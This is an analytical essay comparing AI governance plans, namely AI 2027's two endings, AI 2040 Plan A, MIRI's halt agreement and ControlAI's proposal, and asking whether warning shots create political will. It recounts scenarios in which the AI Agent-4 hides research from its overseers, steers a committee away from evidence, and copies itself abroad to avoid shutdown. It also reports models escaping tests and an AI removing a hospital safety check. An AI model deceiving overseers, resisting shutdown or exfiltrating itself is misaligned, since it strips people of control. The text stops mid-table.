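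The two endings make a good case that an incident can be insufficient. They make a weaker case that one is necessary, because the slowdown could have had another cause even though it follows the leak. The White House was already frightened, and a few more surprises might have persuaded it to slow down. The story also suggests that it takes less of a shock to bring about state control than caution. China nationalizes its AI research without an incident. Washington steadily increases its control before the leak, but no American official with the power to slow OpenBrain down tries to do so.

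AI 2027 is a limited test because it is fiction and both votes are invented. The race ending was written first, as what seemed the most plausible course of events, and the slowdown was added to show a more hopeful outcome as well. The two endings therefore do not mean that a government would slow down half the time. They show that people who have thought hard about AI find it believable that a government would carry on after a loud public warning.

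### What each vote leads to

After the vote to continue, Agent-4 behaves more cautiously and designs Agent-5 to serve it. Agent-5 is superhumanly good at office politics. It knows what evidence would make the Oversight Committee stop and ensures that the committee never sees any, so the leak is the last warning the government gets. In November the Chinese leader offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, partly because his safety researchers have frightened him. Most Americans want to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees.

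By December, people remember that experts had warned of AI-made bioweapons and stock market crashes that never came, and they pay less attention to new warnings. A calm period after a missed warning shot can thus look like proof that there was nothing to worry about, though in the scenario the AI systems kill nearly everyone in 2030.

After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain leaves Agent-4 running at first but locks the memory its copies share, so they have to message each other in English, which weaker models can check. The company also brings in several dozen outside researchers, giving it five times the expertise it had before. They question isolated copies of Agent-4 about the same past research. The copies cannot agree on a story and contradict each other, and the researchers discover that Agent-4 has been hiding results that would have helped humans control it. OpenBrain then shuts it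 down.

In this ending, the memo only has to gain enough time for an investigation, which then finds proof that Agent-4 is dangerous. A committee that demanded conclusive evidence before slowing anything down would never have gotten it.

Even so, the government does not halt AI development. OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1, a less capable model whose reasoning humans can read. Safer-1 speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and DeepCent catches up. In November the President carries out something close to the August plan to protect the lead. He uses the Defense Production Act to effectively shut down the AGI projects of five other American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. He can do this because their leaders cooperate in return for places in the combined project, so no judge considers Mark and Scher's doubts about whether the act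 allows a president to restrict AI.

In December diplomats consider a pause with China, but neither government wants to look weak or trusts the other to comply, so they do nothing. The President later chooses a strategy of beating China, and the two countries agree on a treaty only in July 2028, after superintelligence has arrived and largely negotiated the terms itself.

Superintelligence arrives in April 2028 in the slowdown ending and in December 2027 in the race ending. The greatest public alarm in the story and a favorable vote delay it by about four months. In the story, those months save humanity because the researchers use them to build models they can understand. Readers who think this work would take years will find the slowdown ending optimistic. By the definitions used for the other plans, the government's response to the leak is closer to nationalization than to a halt.

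### If nobody leaks the memo

The slowdown depends on several pieces of luck. Agent-4's scheming has to leave traces, researchers have to notice them, and someone has to be willing to tell a newspaper, even though the company has been getting rid of likely whistleblowers for months. Kokotajlo and colleagues find it "very plausible" that nobody would catch a model like Agent-4.

Without the leak, the memo might still reach the government. About 50 officials have access to OpenBrain's secrets, and the company fears what the White House might do if it learned of a problem on its own. But until October, the government responds to almost everything it learns in private by tightening security and trying to move faster. An official who read the memo might persuade the President to set up the same Oversight Committee, perhaps out of concern about OpenBrain's power. The committee would then meet without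 the pressure from voters, Congress and foreign governments that is half the reason given for the vote to slow down.

A quiet version of 2027 would therefore probably end in something like Aschenbrenner's Project, with OpenBrain's rivals merged into it under government direction. The plan for that merger already exists, and a threat to the American lead would be enough to trigger it. The merged project would depend on Agent-4, and the few people suspicious of Agent-4 would have no public support.

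A government could reduce this dependence on one brave employee. A contract might require OpenBrain to send any such memo to the AI Safety Institute within a day, and allow the institute to suspend a model while it investigated. Nobody in the story adds such a term, although the government changes the contract several times for other reasons. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a later proposal by the same team, does call for more transparency from AI laboratories, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

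### A forecast, not a recommendation

According to its website, *AI 2027* "is not a recommendation or exhortation" and its goal is "predictive accuracy". The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people. Its authors think slowing down is better than racing, but they reject many of the other decisions in both endings. In November 2025 they added that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI when they published, but that their median estimates were somewhat later.

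The scenario should therefore be judged as a forecast of how the American government would behave. The forecast is gloomy because its authors consider it more plausible that officials would ignore the leak. They published it to warn people before anything went wrong, and Axios reports that Vice President JD Vance read it.

Both endings also assume that Agent-4 will not try to escape when humans begin to suspect it. Kokotajlo and colleagues reason that someone would eventually notice an escape, so an AI that is gaining trust would do better to stay where it is, but they admit they could be wrong. In early 2026, researchers working with the AI Futures Project wrote a variant in which Agent-4 does resist, OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, and the government is somewhat more competent.

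In the variant, people die before anyone leaks a memo. A competitor's model updates a hospital network's medicine-dispensing software and removes a safety check to make it run faster. Four patients die, and the company's logs show that the model had identified the risk of overdoses. Protests follow in several states. Congress passes a law requiring companies to give the Energy Department their most advanced models for testing, and approves $1.5 billion for safety research. That is more than Congress achieves after the leak in the original story, but the companies keep racing.

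Agent-4, meanwhile, expects that OpenBrain may shut it down, and lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. The memo leaks shortly afterward. The government spends a week testing the model, concludes that it is probably misaligned, and orders OpenBrain to turn it off. For the first time, it seriously considers a pause with China. These are sensible decisions, but they come about a month after the researchers first circulated their memo. By then Agent-4 is in China. Before DeepCent freezes its copies, the model sends itself to cryptocurrency mines and rented servers around the world, where the American government cannot order it shut down.

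## AI 2040: Plan A, the same authors' proposal for a US–China deal

In the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, the United States and China agree on a treaty only after superintelligence exists. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, they make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Unlike *AI 2027*, *Plan A* is a recommendation, so the American government in the story does what its authors would advise.

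### What the two governments would agree

Under the deal, as Kokotajlo summarized it for 80,000 Hours, neither country would let AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves as fast as possible. Data centers that train models would publish records of their work, while those that only serve customers would keep conversations private. Slower progress and public methods would let companies in other countries catch up, so that no company or government had a monopoly. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the data centers that the other had built since signing it. Chips could contain kill switches that the rival controls. The United States could also build its data centers in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese troops, and China could build its data centers in Canada.

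In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed to both scenarios but speaks for himself, adds that chipmakers would sell only to licensed customers. The plan's authors estimate that inspectors could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. The two governments would raise a ceiling on AI capability together, and each would regulate its own companies. Most of the plan is therefore a form of licensing, with two temporary halts. The first lasts about six months in 2029, while engineers install monitoring equipment. The second comes in the 2030s, when AI matches top human experts and nobody yet knows how to control anything smarter.

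The United States would give up its lead in algorithms but keep its lead in computing hardware. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect the economy to grow so fast, even under the deal, that governments would limit it to one doubling a year. Alexander hopes this growth will win over people who want faster progress, since they could still have a cure for cancer by 2035. But a president would have to give up the country's algorithmic secrets years before most of these benefits arrived.

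### What moves the president in the story

The story has no great shock before the deal. In 2027, AI is much as it was in 2026, though the companies are richer. Congress passes an AI Transparency Act that, according to a summary by SmarterX, changes little. By 2028, the data centers under construction cost twice the US military budget. AI has begun to affect the job market and becomes the main issue in the presidential election. The candidates argue over several plans, and the unnamed winner carries out the one he or she campaigned on.

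Alexander also mentions several "Mythos moments", capability milestones that convince the government it is losing control of the situation. The name refers to Anthropic's model Mythos, which broke out of a test environment and contacted a researcher when the company told it to try. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that "basically nothing important" happens in the story until the deal with China, and he now regrets this. Neither he nor Alexander describes a disaster, a theft or a leak as the cause.

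Plan A relies on visible progress and economic disruption to alarm voters, and on an election to turn their alarm into policy. It then assumes a willing leader. Kokotajlo says the story "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend". Alexander says the story makes America wise "by narrative fiat", while other countries have to behave believably.

That assumption matters because the same events could lead a president to race. Alexander wrote in 2025 that AI hacking would put intense pressure on governments to step in, but would hurt the case for a pause because nobody would want China's automated hackers to get ahead. In Plan A, analysts also warn the president that slowing down alone would help China. The president responds by offering China a deal, but another president could hear the same briefing and order more data centers, so the milestones explain why the government acts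 but not why it chooses this plan.

Alexander defends publishing such a plan by citing the economist Milton Friedman's idea that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes the future. On this view, the authors do not need to know what the crisis will be. However, the plan would have to suit the crisis that comes, and in an election about jobs, voters might demand unemployment benefits rather than Chinese inspectors in American data centers.

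### What Kokotajlo expects to persuade governments

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo gives Americans three reasons to want a deal, none of which requires an incident. AI systems might escape human control, a few people might use them to seize power, and rival countries might go to war to stop whoever is ahead. He hopes that people who reject two of these reasons will accept the third. For example, an intelligence officer who trusts the technology might still fear a chief executive with an army of superintelligences. The deal needs a president's approval, but he admits that presidents and heads of AI companies are the hardest to convince, because they may hope to control the army themselves.

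Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably do not take loss of control seriously and believe that time is on their side. They might change their minds after enough incidents like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked the company Hugging Face, or if they realize that America's advantage in computing hardware will keep them behind. He guesses that the United States would be more reluctant than China, because a country in the lead tends to think things are going well.

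He also argues that governments can change course quickly. The Trump administration opposed almost all AI regulation, then ordered a halt to the deployment of one of Anthropic's Claude models because it feared that users could get around the safeguards. This is good evidence that an administration can act suddenly without a disaster. But restricting one company's product is much easier than publishing the whole industry's research methods.

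The AI Futures Project has also run about 100 war games, most of which start a few months before AI systems can automate AI research. Players representing the United States and China sometimes agree to shut down their data centers, often after an incident such as an AI escaping, but by then it is usually too late. In about four games, a rogue AI led to an international shutdown, and the game ended with governments running secret projects on smuggled chips while the AI moved from laptop to laptop to avoid the police.

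These games are only weak evidence because they reflect what the players believe about governments, but they fit Plan A badly. Kokotajlo says that the public in the games is usually very angry but accomplishes little, whereas in Plan A an election changes everything. The organizers also ran about ten games that began with both governments already interested in such a deal. Those went much better on average, but they can't show where that interest would come from.

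### How likely he thinks it is

The authors gave the plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening when they published it. Kokotajlo raised his own estimate from 15 to 18 percent because of the Hugging Face incident, according to Kevin Frazier, who interviewed him for Lawfare on August 3, 2026. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate for Plan D, in which companies race as fast as they can, from 30 to 20 percent. He was encouraged that about 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition asking for governments to be able to slow AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic broadly endorsed the petition.

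The incident made Kokotajlo much less confident that governments would do nothing, but only slightly more confident that they would choose his plan. Of the ten points that Plan D lost, three went to his plan and seven to other outcomes, which might include a modest American slowdown, sabotage of Chinese AI or a complete shutdown. The numbers are one person's guesses, and a change of three points is small, but they suggest that political will after a warning shot may lead to a measure that the plan's supporters did not have in mind.

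The November 2028 election may also come too late. Kokotajlo thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of that year. The deal in the story starts in 2029 because Thomas Larsen, who led the project, expects somewhat slower progress.

This is one reason Kokotajlo would now start with regulation at home. He credits the critic Richard Ngo, who argues that the scenario reinforces the idea of a race with China and so makes American regulation seem to depend on Chinese consent. Kokotajlo replies that he was trying to address Washington as it is, but accepts that Ngo may be right. Much of the American public already wants strict rules, whatever China does. Kokotajlo also expects China to take an American offer more seriously if the US government has already restricted its own companies. Starting at home would probably require a smaller shock, since Congress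 could act without waiting for Beijing.

### Objections about political will

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten calls the plan a fantasy and thinks the deal would need a right-wing president with firm support, just as only a president with Richard Nixon's reputation could have managed the opening to China. Kokotajlo's general answer is that he never claimed the deal was likely, and that people are bad at predicting what will become politically possible. The order against Claude supports his answer, since it came from a right-wing administration. But the objection is still strong, because Plan A also needs later presidents to keep the deal. In about two of the war games, a new administration lifted the restrictions, companies rushed to superintelligence, and misaligned AI systems took over.

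Dave Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that even a determined president could not do all this alone. Private companies own the laboratories, Congress controls the money, courts hear property claims, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. "An election mandate is not an administrative apparatus," he writes. Kokotajlo's newer suggestions partly meet this objection. He would like a law that lets the government stop an intelligence explosion, with a congressional committee or the Supreme Court as a check on the president. But Congress would have to pass that law before the crisis, and in the story it has passed only minor reforms by then.

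A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan asks why an alarmed government would leave AI in private hands at all. In an election about AI, a promise to take over the companies would be a simpler message than a promise of mutual inspections. Kokotajlo's reason to oppose nationalization is that it could put every American AI system under one man's control. That makes it a bad idea, but voters might still prefer it. Plan A would be in trouble if the public were angry enough to act but chose a rival measure.

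Other critics think the plan asks for too little. In a discussion of the scenario by the AI Futures Project, one commenter argues that humanity's best hope is a sudden surge of political will, and that campaigners must have a strict enough plan ready to make use of it. Plan A would control data centers but make research public. If someone discovered a way to train superhuman AI on modest hardware, they could do it outside the inspected data centers. The commenter would let only vetted researchers learn advanced methods, make it a crime to spread them, and preferably close the laboratories. MIRI's proposed agreement, which also restricts research, is closer to this.

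Kokotajlo replies that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe, but that he is open to a harsher version "if the political will for it manifests". He also says that Plan S, in which governments allow existing models but ban new ones, "might even be better than Plan A". He thus concedes much of the objection. He prefers Plan A partly because he guesses it would be easier to agree on and would last longer.

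Astral Codex Ten gives reasons to expect a ban to fail. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, and the last major arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026. China might also hide about 1.5 percent of its chips and use them to build superintelligence, which Plan A estimates would take more than a decade. Plan A tries to finish the safety research before collapse or cheating becomes a serious problem. Kokotajlo says he might support Plan S instead if governments could keep a ban in place for several decades.

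By September 2026, a commenter on the forum post *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* thought that recent momentum favored a shutdown, and asked why campaigners were not using it. A shutdown and Plan A can be compatible. In several of the war games, governments first shut down AI development and then began to rebuild it slowly and openly, much as Plan A recommends. If a frightened public demands a shutdown, its leaders could agree to one and negotiate the rest later.

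### What the authors advise without a deal

Plan A has fallbacks in case negotiations fail. Under Plan C, the United States would use part of its lead, which Kokotajlo puts at about six months, for safety work. Under Plan B, it would also try to slow China down, with anything from strict export controls to cyberattacks or even missile strikes. Kokotajlo considers both plans dangerous because they let the race continue and allow only months of delay. In the authors' short scenarios for both plans, talks fail because the United States will not let China verify US compliance.

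Kokotajlo would rather the United States act now. He told 80,000 Hours that AI companies may use about half their computing power for research and training, and suggested a law limiting that share to 20 percent, with the rest going to customers. He guesses this would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent. It might slow China too, since Chinese companies copy many American methods. He also recommends better protection for whistleblowers, more AI experts in government, and a serious effort to locate the world's chips.

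None of this requires a warning shot, and some of it would make a later deal easier. If both governments wanted a deal tomorrow, inspectors could go to the data centers and check that the chips were switched off, but customers would lose service while engineers spent six to 18 months building monitored replacements. If companies developed equipment in advance that prevented existing data centers from training large models, those data centers could stay open, and a president would need less political will to sign.

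## MIRI's halt: an agreement to be sought now and kept ready for a crisis

Some critics of Plan A wanted campaigners to have a stricter plan ready for a sudden surge of political will. MIRI had published one eight months earlier, an international agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues in November 2025. It would stop the development of more capable general AI everywhere, perhaps for decades. MIRI wants governments to adopt it before anything goes wrong but accepts that a crisis may be what persuades them.

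### What governments would sign

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council. They would be its only members at first, and it could act only when both agreed. Other countries would join later, attracted by security and access to computing power or pressured by sanctions.

The ban on training runs above 10^24 operations would apply to new models. People would keep existing models, but developers could put at most 10^23 operations into training them further, too little to improve them much. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations, and companies had published the weights of many of them, so governments could no longer withdraw those.

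A developer planning a run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would have to submit its code and data, use only methods from an approved list, and get written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the data center. Owners of clusters with more than 16 H100 chips would have to declare them. Owners of large data centers could leave their chips in place, while owners of small clusters might have to move theirs to a monitored site and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues chose the 16-chip limit partly because a cluster that size, running at half capacity, would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24.

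A government that caught another country building superintelligence could respond with sanctions, then cyberattacks and, as a last resort, narrowly targeted airstrikes. A country could withdraw from the agreement after a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

Scher and colleagues see no political will for their draft agreement yet. They wrote it because they think any leaders who become alarmed will need measures they can adopt quickly.

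### Two ways to use an off switch

MIRI separates the ability to stop AI development from the decision to stop it. It calls the ability an off switch, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects worldwide. In its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI mainly asks governments to "preserve the option to halt". An official could support that without believing that superintelligence is near or would be hostile, because an off switch would also help against terrorists and rogue states.

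MIRI's April 2026 *Summary* of the agenda describes two ways in which governments might use the switch. They might agree to a short pause after an AI disaster that the United States or the whole world recognized as a warning shot, to deal with the immediate danger. Or they might pause without waiting for a disaster, since they may get no warning before the catastrophe. Either way, they would use the pause to set up a moratorium lasting years or decades.

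The research agenda adds an emergency stage before the pause, for cases such as an AI that has copied itself out of its developer's control and is trying to gain power. This stage is optional, because humanity could stop earlier. The pause might begin in the United States alone. The United States would use its lead to negotiate, and the sacrifice involved in stopping would show China that it was serious. MIRI thinks an international pause from the start would probably be safer and easier to sell politically.

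The agenda leaves open who would control the switch and what evidence would justify using it. Using it on a false alarm would be expensive, but waiting too long could be fatal. A disaster would make the decision much easier, because everyone could see the reason for it. Without one, officials would have to act on test results and forecasts, much as the closely divided committee in *AI 2027* had to act on a memo. Using the switch before a disaster, as MIRI prefers, therefore requires more persuasion than using it afterward.

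*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes technical means that governments could put in place beforehand. Some are quick to set up. Intelligence agencies probably already know where the largest data centers are, and Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to begin monitoring every cluster above 10,000 H100s on the first day of an agreement, above 1,000 by the tenth day and above 100 by the hundredth. They expect it to take two years to reach the smallest clusters covered by the rules, although their draft gives governments 120 days to register them all.

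Other parts are slow, such as developing chips that could report or limit their own use even if a state tried to get around the controls, which would take an estimated two to five years. If governments started only after a disaster, they would have to rely on inspectors in data centers and close any site where the inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing. With an off switch built in advance, governments could shut down less.

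### The steps before a ban

Scher and colleagues also sketch a slower, six-stage route, which they call hypothetical and do not recommend as such. In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders would promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. Both countries would also start tracking chips and make limited declarations of what they found. In the second, they would open secure channels between senior officials, tell each other once a year about their most important AI systems, and give notice of large training runs.

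Negotiations on training limits begin only in the third stage, while inspectors test ways of checking compliance. The full agreement takes effect in the fourth. In the last two stages, the world would work out how to build superintelligence safely, and then build it.

Arms control has often developed in this way, and the early steps are politically easy. A president could agree to a hotline without upsetting investors. The third stage is much harder because it bars companies from training their next models, and nothing in the six stages would make leaders willing to do that. Trust between the two governments would reduce each one's fear that the other was cheating, but both could still prefer to keep building.

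MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the agreement suggests that governments might act if there is a crisis or near miss, if public support for regulation surges, or if policymakers come to understand the danger better. It adds that many policies have lacked political will until they suddenly had it. That is true of policies that governments eventually adopted, but it leaves out the proposals that never gained political will.

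The stages also have no dates. If governments spent three years on each of the first three, the ban would start in the tenth year, but MIRI thinks AI that could cause a catastrophe may arrive in the 2020s. A crisis could shorten the process, and the early stages would still help because officials would already know whom to call and where the chips were.

### Why MIRI would not wait for a disaster

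Yudkowsky and Soares expect no warning shot from a superintelligence itself, and they doubt that a weaker AI would give a clear one. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that the visible danger may not grow in proportion to an AI's ability, and that an AI may do nothing very alarming while it is still weak enough to be harmless.

They also expect people to get used to bad signs. They recall that around 2010 some people argued the world would surely take notice if an AI ever lied to its makers or tried to escape. By August 2025 AI models had done both in laboratory tests, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe the response as a collective shrug. People explained each case away by saying that the model tried only occasionally, that the test was contrived, or that the model was perhaps playing a role. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a slightly more serious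 attempt the next year would no longer be news.

If a weak AI does cause a disaster, companies may call for more AI, and not only for pandemic defense. If a terrorist got around a model's safeguards, for example, the model's maker could say that it was not smart enough to notice the trick and that the remedy is a smarter model. That lesson would not lead governments to a halt. Yudkowsky and Soares think a disaster would lead to a ban on superintelligence mainly if people in government already wanted one. They compare this with the American officials who used the September 11 attacks to pursue a war in Iraq they already favored.

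AI engineers might also fail to learn from a disaster. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line and redesigned the spacecraft. An AI company whose model misbehaves cannot trace the behavior to a comparable fault, so it retrains the model until the behavior becomes rare.

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 post that grades several kinds of possible incident, reaches a similar conclusion. It says it is "quite plausible" that no incident will produce an adequate response, and it advises policymakers not to wait for one.

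Events in 2026 give these arguments mixed support. In *The current bottleneck is political will*, an EA Forum post, the head of a think tank writes that Anthropic's model Fable 5 briefly got policymakers' attention, but that they are still worried about the wrong risks. The writer admits an interest, because the think tank works on persuading policymakers. But after OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July, politicians in two countries proposed bills to ban superintelligence. That was more than indifference, though those politicians may already have been worried, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect.

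Waiting for a crisis also has a practical drawback. Scher and colleagues want to stop dangerous systems before anyone trains them, because a finished model can do harm whenever someone runs it, so their draft treaty focuses on training and lets people keep running existing models. But a warning shot would come from a model that already exists. If that model could write computer viruses or do AI research, a ban on new training would leave it running, and thieves might already have copied its weights. Governments would then also have to control how people use AI, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive measures. MIRI's draft is better suited to the time before a disaster, and campaigners who want to be ready for a crisis would need a second, harsher one.

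The halt also becomes harder to enforce over time as chips spread. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. They think large secret state facilities probably did not exist in 2025. They also think governments may build them once they understand what superintelligence would mean for their power. Chip manufacturing, now concentrated in a few companies, may spread too.

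One objection is that governments could stop too early. Nobody knows at what scale of training AI becomes dangerous, and if that scale is a thousand times higher than MIRI's limit, the world would give up years of useful technology for nothing. Scher and colleagues answer that the same uncertainty is a reason for caution, and that leaders could shorten an unnecessary halt but could not undo a superintelligence. Their comparison is sound, but under their proposed rules the Executive Council can loosen the limits only if both members agree. If one government came to value the halt as a way to hold back the other, it could block any loosening.

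### What two years of delay would do to the limits

The best-quantified reason to act soon is that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After a delay of *t* years, governments would have to lower the cap from 10^24 to 10^24 / 3^*t* operations to block the same models. They would have to lower the monitoring threshold, and the largest cluster size allowed without monitoring, at the same rate.

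| Delay | Ban training above | Monitor training above | Largest unmonitored cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^24 operations | 10^22 operations | 16 H100s |
| One year | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^21 | about 5 H100s |
| Two years | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^21 | about 2 H100s |

The cap must therefore drop to a third of its original level after one year and to a ninth after two. The starting values reflect the algorithms of mid-2025, so if the trend has held, the first reduction was already due by autumn 2026.

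If governments left the cap at 10^24 operations, it would allow better and better models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, three times the limit. A year later, a developer could match it with about 10^24. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would initially need two years to train a model at the limit. If it started a year later, it could match that model in about eight months, and if it started two years later, in less than three months.

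The last column of the table is the most worrying. A well-funded university laboratory owns about 16 H100s, and two would have cost only about $60,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues expect clusters below 100 chips to be hard to find already, and their timetable for locating hardware lists a single H100 as "never". If the monitoring limit fell to a third of its level each year, it would reach one H100 after two and a half years. It would reach ordinary consumer computers one to two years after that, since an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most of them. The agreement could not then work without searching people's homes, which its drafters consider morally unacceptable.

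These figures are not a deadline, because Scher and colleagues set the original cap below the level at which they expected models to be dangerous. A government could let progress use up some of that safety margin before lowering the limit, although nobody knows how large it is. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, nearly two years' progress at the usual rate. A second discovery of that size a week before an agreement was signed would lower the equivalent cap to about 1.4 × 10^23.

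If the draft's limits on research worked, they would slow this decline from the day the agreement was signed, but nothing could reverse the decline that had already happened during the delay. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could watch the researchers, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

### The campaign for a halt

MIRI worked mainly on technical research from 2000 until about 2022. It began shifting to policy and public communication in mid-2023 and announced the change in early 2024. Its largest effort since then has been Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which MIRI described in its summer 2025 newsletter as a "major attempt to warn the policy world and the general public".

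The book came out in September 2025 and became a New York Times bestseller. That December, MIRI (2025) reported that it had also held many conversations with policymakers, arranged many public appearances for the two writers, and published the online supplement and several governance papers. The draft agreement appeared in November. In 2026 the institute published short versions of the research agenda and the agreement for people unlikely to read a fifty-page report. In June, MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a new channel for AI news and analysis, and noted that a Spanish edition of the book was on sale. MIRI has since compiled a memo of statements by Chinese officials and prominent figures since 2017 to show that China is willing to discuss global rules for AI.

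The memo answers American officials' frequent objection that China would never agree. It is useful evidence that Beijing will talk, but general statements in favor of AI governance are much weaker evidence that Beijing would let American inspectors approve its training runs.

Most of these results measure MIRI's output and book sales. The campaign's effect on government is harder to judge. Soares, now MIRI's president, offered some evidence in *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes* ("If I'm right, there will be no survivors"), a 2026 interview with the Brazilian magazine Exame. He pointed to the American export controls on Anthropic's models, a remark by the Chinese leader Xi Jinping about not losing control of the technology, and Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a pause. He wants the United States and China to treat AI chips like the uranium and plutonium in nuclear weapons, with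 known locations and international monitoring.

Bills to ban superintelligence followed in Britain and the United States in September 2026. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports both bills and connects them to fears that powerful systems would escape human control. Alex Sobel, a member of the British Parliament, introduced his on September 8 with support from several parties. It would ban superintelligence in Britain and require the government to work for an international ban. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill with similar aims in the United States. MIRI's agreement would still need China even if both bills became law.

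MIRI can't take full credit for these bills either. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, which lobbied for a ban in both countries, mostly credits events. He writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that lawmakers recognized the danger when an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning that superintelligence could kill everyone, at the end of a summer in which OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test. Miotti also mentions an earlier success, an open letter of October 2025 whose signers ranged from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The letter came a month after MIRI's book and well before the break-in, so it shows that persuasion can win prominent supporters without a disaster. The bills followed both persuasion and incidents, and nobody can separate their effects.

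Soares seems to count on both. He told Exame that he does not think there are decades to negotiate, but that international agreements tend to come quickly in times of crisis. That is encouraging if a crisis comes, but it suggests that without one the negotiations could take longer than he thinks the world has.

### If persuasion fails and no crisis comes

MIRI advises governments that will not agree to a halt to build the "off switch" first, so that they could halt later. This fallback is realistic because some of its parts have supporters with motives other than preventing extinction. Officials trying to stop smuggling would like to know where the chips are, and generals would like a hotline to Beijing. Scher and colleagues list other measures that a US administration could begin at once, such as confidential reports from AI laboratories to the government, an interagency group to assess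 new models, and plans for responding to AI emergencies.

But the off switch needs political will too. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes winning over key decision makers as the hardest part of building it. A government might also build most of it for a different purpose. A register of every large cluster and tight security at the laboratories would help a president halt AI development, but would be just as useful for merging the companies into a national project. The paper acknowledges that preparations for one would often serve the other, and it describes a national project as extremely dangerous.

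An off switch also becomes outdated. If governments built one in 2027 to find clusters of 16 H100s, by 2030 it would have to find much smaller clusters, unless chip technology or research controls had kept up. Governments would have to keep improving a system that they had never used and that many officials might consider a waste of money.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the race to AGI, raises a deeper problem for both halves of MIRI's plan. In the model, each side decides whether to deploy a powerful AI first or follow its rival, and a disaster would hurt both sides equally whoever caused it. A warning shot makes both sides expect a worse disaster. But that cost appears in the payoffs for both going first and following, so it cancels out when they compare the two, and the pressure to go first remains. If each side believes its own AI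 is safer than its rival's, the warning makes them race faster.

The same reasoning should apply to persuasion, since a convincing book also raises the harm leaders expect from a disaster. MIRI could persuade both governments that superintelligence is terrifying and still see them race, each hoping that its own version would be less terrible. This result depends on the model's assumptions that the winner takes nearly everything and that each side can only lead or follow. MIRI's agreement is meant to add another option, in which neither side builds superintelligence and each can check on the other. It also tries to change the payoffs with sanctions and the threat of force. The model therefore gives MIRI a reason to have a verifiable treaty ready and to convince leaders that no country can control a superintelligence, because an official who believes only that China's version would be dangerous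 has a reason to hurry.

Scher and colleagues would accept less than they ask for, writing that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, though it might not be enough. They also hope to win support from people with other worries, since a halt would delay mass unemployment, make AI weapons harder to develop, and keep a few executives from gaining enormous power. A coalition of workers, generals and parents might support a halt without any incident and without agreeing that AI could kill everyone. But workers who fear for their jobs may settle for wage insurance, and generals who fear Chinese weapons may prefer to build American ones.

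If all of this fails, MIRI has few other proposals that it believes would work. Its agenda includes research on how to make a national project somewhat safer, and on how its leaders could recognize that it was too dangerous and move to a halt. A few officials would then have to make that decision in the middle of a race, and they would probably need to see something frightening before they stopped.

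## A Narrow Path: persuading legislators before any incident

While MIRI keeps its treaty ready for a crisis, ControlAI focuses on persuading legislators before one happens. It published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024, and that December its staff began meeting British politicians to ask them to support binding rules for the most powerful AI.

### What the plan asks of governments

The plan has three phases and aims to delay superintelligence for at least 20 years. In Phase 0 (Safety), countries would immediately pass laws and set up institutions to stop anyone from building AI that people cannot control. Phase 1 (Stability) would add international institutions to keep rivalry between states or a rogue group from undoing the national laws. In Phase 2 (Flourishing), scientists would use the time to learn how to measure intelligence and to design powerful AI that stays under human control.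 Like Plan A, this is a delay with a purpose, but about twice as long.

Plan A starts with a deal between Washington and Beijing. ControlAI wants individual countries to act first and then press the others to join a treaty. Its *The Direct Institutional Plan* lists measures each country could take immediately: ban the deliberate development of superintelligence, along with dangerous abilities such as hacking and automated AI research; require companies to show, before running a system, that it will not use forbidden abilities; and require licenses for advanced AI.

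ControlAI's policy brief *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* describes the licenses in more detail. Britain and the United States had already opened AI safety institutes, and ControlAI would turn these into independent regulators that issue three kinds of license.

| License | Who needs it | Main condition |
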